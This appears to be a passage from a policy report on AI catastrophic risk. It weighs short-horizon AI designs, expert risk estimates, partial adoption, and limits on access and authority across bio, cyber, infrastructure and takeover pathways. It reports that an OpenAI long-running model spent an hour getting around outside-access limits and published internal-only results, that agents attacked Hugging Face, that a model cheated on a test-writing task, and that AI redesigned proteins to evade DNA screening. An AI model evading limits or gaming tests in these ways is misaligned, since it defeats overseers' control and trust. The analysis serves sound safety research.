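A month later, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. The team worked only on computers. Before publishing, it spent months with suppliers and biosecurity organisations improving the software. The updated versions caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. IBBIS, an international organisation that works on DNA screening, now controls access to the study's sensitive data.

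Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the design tools. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but warned that further training might undo the protection. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will protect less.

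To turn any of these results into a weapon, someone would still have to acquire the materials, produce the agent, confirm that it does what the model predicted, and deliver it. The trial by Hong and colleagues covered only part of production and found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models on the core tasks. More than two years after models first beat experts at troubleshooting, no published study shows AI enabling a novice to complete a whole project of this kind.

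That is already a longer lag than in hacking, which supports the view that the order depends on the domain. But the two lags are measured differently. AISI's hacking tests measure what a model can do alone, while the laboratory trial measured what beginners could do with a model's help. Much of the delay in biology also comes from physical work, which a model cannot do just by becoming more reliable at answering questions.

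### What a gap means for safeguards

While AI can do dangerous single steps but can't carry out long plans, the leading danger is misuse by people who can already plan and do the remaining work. Making the AI short-sighted helps little during this period, because it couldn't have completed a long plan anyway. The GTG-1002 attacks came to light in November 2025, within the year between the first expert-level successes and the first complete chain. In those attacks, people decided when Claude should move from one stage to the next.

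Safeguards that wait for an AI to complete a whole attack may therefore come too late for this kind of misuse. Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber trigger that is met when an AI's success rate on an entire simulated intrusion is reliably above zero. On AISI's test, no AI could have met it before 2026. By then, skilled attackers could have been getting help with hard steps for up to a year.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a rule that avoids this problem. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cyber risk if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A model with the first ability would qualify even if it could not link the steps of a full attack.

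The gap also lasts longer for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind the leading closed models on single tasks and about seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI is less confident in the second figure because it comes from fewer tests. If it is right, people who can link the steps themselves get unsupervised help about three months earlier than the simulated-network results alone would suggest.

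Once an AI can link the steps, limits on its persistence matter more. They would stop an unskilled user from handing over a whole attack and a misaligned system from carrying out a long plan of its own. However, *Beyond pass@1* found that agents were most reliable on long tasks when the work was divided into short pieces and the agent was restarted for each one. A limit on run length forces users to work this way, so it might hardly hinder a well-organised user unless automatic restarts are also controlled.

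### How to tell that the gap has closed

For hacking, the most useful test would start the model outside a realistic network and set it against an experienced security team. According to Mathur, AISI plans to test future versions of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, which would provide part of this test. Evaluators would also run each stage separately. If the model finished the whole attack about as often as its results on the separate stages predict, linking the stages would no longer be the obstacle. A real intrusion in which investigators found that people had supplied only the goal would be stronger evidence.

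For industrial systems, a model would have to work out how to cause a particular physical effect at a plant it had never seen, then cause it without people approving each action. The Booz Allen test came close to showing this only for simple disruption.

Biology needs two tests, both using harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials. In the first, novices using current models would attempt a complete project, including obtaining the materials and linking every task. If many more of them finished than in a group with only the internet, AI would be supplying the skill they lacked, but people would still be keeping the project going. In the second, AI agents would run an automated laboratory from a broad request to a tested product, handling failed experiments and broken equipment themselves. Only success in the second test would show that an AI could sustain a biological project without a person.

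## How much catastrophic risk would short-horizon designs remove overall?

The benefit of short-sighted AI depends on how much of the total risk comes from pathways that need a persistent AI. A simple estimate multiplies two numbers for each pathway and adds up the results:

share of risk removed = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here w is a pathway's share of all catastrophic risk from AI, and f is the fraction of that pathway's risk that a short-horizon design prevents. Such a design limits the AI's goals to a single short episode and limits how long the AI can run without a person restarting it.

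Suppose all the risk comes from either misalignment or misuse, and a short-horizon design prevents 80% of the misalignment risk and 20% of the misuse risk. Both percentages are invented.

| Illustration | Where the reader thinks the risk lies | Calculation | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly misalignment | 70% misalignment, 30% misuse | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 | 62% |
| Mostly misuse | 30% misalignment, 70% misuse | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 | 38% |

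The two readers agree about what the design does, so their answers differ by 24 percentage points only because they disagree about where the danger comes from.

People also dispute the prevention rates. If myopic training often failed to produce short-sighted goals, the design might prevent only 30% of misalignment risk. The first reader's answer would then fall from 62% to 27%.

### Published estimates of the weights

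*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) comes close to measuring the weight of each pathway. In it, 75 researchers assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse and a war that would not have happened without advances in AI.

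If a short horizon affected everything outside the misalignment scenarios the way it affects misuse, the design would remove 50% of the risk. But the respondents disagreed widely. At least one person gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey also counted futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently short of its potential.

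A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers smaller catastrophes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions and could revise their answers after seeing those of others. Assuming no new precautions, they gave weapons and cyberattacks an average 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and misaligned AI about 17%. If we count only these two risks, misalignment has a weight of 17/38, or about 45%, and the design would remove about 47% of the total.

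That figure is very rough, because the study's categories overlap. One of them, "dangerous capabilities", which experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, covers misuse, misalignment and accidents. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the two numbers may have come from different people. Saeri and colleagues caution that the experts may have pictured different kinds of harm. A cyberattack, for example, can cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

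Accidents matter more for events close to the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Respondents most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from deliberate weaponization or transport accidents.

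Accidents don't require a persistent goal, so a short horizon would rarely prevent them. Suppose that accidents make up 50% of the risk at this scale, misuse 40% and misalignment 10%. If the design prevents 5% of the accidents, and prevents misuse and misalignment at the same rates as before, it removes only about 19% of the total risk. These weights are invented, but they show that a reader could reasonably expect short horizons to greatly reduce the risk of human extinction and do little to reduce the risk of a disaster that kills 50 people.

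The benefit also depends on how large the total risk is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Their median probability by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Halving the risk would therefore lower the probability by one percentage point in the slow case and five in the rapid one.

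### How uncertain one pathway can be

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

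When Parry and colleagues asked a different panel a similar question after o3's result, the median was again 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% one might have expected. A quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, a 200-fold range. Among those who answered again after seeing the results of the Hong trial, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question also covered accidental releases, so only part of the probability concerns misuse.

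*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a narrower case, an epidemic caused by a terrorist acting alone. It estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI greatly increased the number of science students with the necessary laboratory skills and also helped with the operational side of an attack. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

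Specialists and general forecasters also disagree about the worst outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in an earlier forecasting tournament, the median biorisk expert gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing human extinction, 100 times the median superforecaster's figure. When estimates for a single pathway differ this much, nobody can calculate its share of the total risk precisely.

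### When only some developers adopt the design

These calculations assume that every developer adopts short horizons. Suppose instead that ten developers build long-running agents, that each developer has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that switching to a short-horizon design eliminates a developer's risk.

| Developers that switch | Total risk if each has a 1% chance | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 50% chance |
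|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| Five | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| Nine | 1% | 10% | 50% |

If each developer's risk is small, the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the number of developers that switch to short-horizon designs, but if each developer's risk is large, half of them can switch and the overall risk of catastrophe will barely change.

The risks may also not be independent, because if all ten developers train their systems in a similar way, the systems may share a fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training method produces an AI that would escape and cause a catastrophe whoever built it. The risk is then 10% whether one developer uses the method or all ten do.

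Partial adoption is even less effective against misuse, because attackers can choose their supplier. One company that still sells long-running agents, or publishes the weights of a capable model, could supply them all. Similarly, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the Saeri study, points out that the world may still be at risk if one country restricts dangerous AI and others do not.

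### What developers would give up

The industry is moving towards longer runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI says this persistence makes such models useful but gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around limits on outside access, then published results it had been told to share only inside the company.

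OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. It then restored limited access, choosing to supervise long runs rather than shorten them.

OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It also reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access. But it published this on 20 July, the day it recognised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a few quiet weeks with one model are weak evidence about its agents in general.

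A developer that gave up long horizons would lose some solutions that people could not have thought of. Marklund and colleagues give the example of people rewarding an AI for curing cancer when they don't know how to cure it themselves. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has this drawback, but their small experiments don't show how large it would be on a long project.

### Whether the loss is worth it

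A modest loss of performance is easiest to justify where a failure would be very expensive. Suppose that a short-horizon system for running a power grid is worth $10 million a year less to the operator than a long-horizon one, but prevents 80% of the chance that a misaligned system does $1 billion of damage. It is worth using if that chance is above

10 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 1.25% a year

A grid operator also has less need for new strategies than a research laboratory, because its engineers already know how to run a grid. Marklund and colleagues give some theoretical support for accepting a weaker system. In their model of an AI with a fixed objective based on outcomes, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The operator would still have to find the right amount, and limiting capability is not the same as limiting foresight.

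Competition makes this choice unstable, because much of the $1 billion of damage would fall on other people. If the operator expected to pay only $100 million of it, the short-horizon system would make financial sense only if the chance of disaster exceeded 12.5% a year. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem among AI developers, where a company that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while society as a whole gets the benefit.

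Customers may also be unable to see the benefit of short-horizon designs. In the MONA experiment on writing tests, a buyer who compared only the measured scores would have chosen the model that cheated.

Rules that apply to every supplier would reduce this pressure. If the law made the operator insure against the full $1 billion, the threshold would return to 1.25%, as long as the insurer charged less for the safer system. The experts in the Saeri study put the chance of a catastrophe caused by competition between developers at about 17%, and expected practical measures by companies and governments to cut it to about 7%. The study did not specify the measures.

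A short-horizon requirement therefore looks feasible for power grids and similar uses, where a regulator can impose it on everyone. But a rule for the AI in a grid's control room would not stop an outsider's long-running agent from attacking the grid. A voluntary limit across the AI industry would probably not last while customers pay for longer runs.

### Limiting foresight or limiting what the AI can reach

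Limits on access to capable models and dangerous materials work whether or not the AI plans far ahead. So do limits on what an AI may do without approval and which systems it can reach.

A study by Williams and colleagues estimates how much access limits could reduce the risk from biological weapons. The median expert gave a 1.25% annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and made the safeguards hard to bypass, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about 90% of the increase above the 0.3% baseline. The forecast assumes that governments and companies carry them out, but models with published weights are already available.

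Limits on horizon and limits on access can also complement each other. Suppose misalignment and misuse each make up half the risk, and access limits prevent 60% of misuse and 10% of misalignment. Access limits alone would remove 35% of the total, and the short-horizon design alone would remove 50%. If their effects were independent, together they would remove 75%.

Limits on authority and connections have a practical advantage when only some developers cooperate. A plant's owner can keep every AI away from the plant's safety systems, no matter who built the AI. Limits on foresight and on access to models depend much more on what every developer does.

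| Pathway | Limiting foresight and run length | Limiting access | Limiting authority and connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Helps little, because a person can keep the project going | Probably helps most, especially if suppliers also screen orders | Helps where an automated laboratory would do the work |
| Network intrusions | Makes an attacker supervise more of the work | Helps while developers control the model, but much less once they publish its weights | Helps if the network's owner restricts what an intruder can reach |
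| Attacks on infrastructure | Helps little against a state that already has access, or an attack that takes minutes | Helps against less capable attackers; a state may have its own models | Probably helps most, through isolated controls and separate safety systems |
| Single triggering action | Does almost nothing | Helps little if the AI is already in place | Helps most, by removing one of the four conditions for such an act |
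| Takeover or lasting escape | Could help most, if the AI's goals really are short-sighted | Helps little, because the AI itself is the danger | Buys time, but a capable AI may find a way around the limits |
| Gradual disempowerment | Helps little, because each AI may already care only about its current task | Helps little, because ordinary use causes the problem | Helps if people keep important decisions despite competition |
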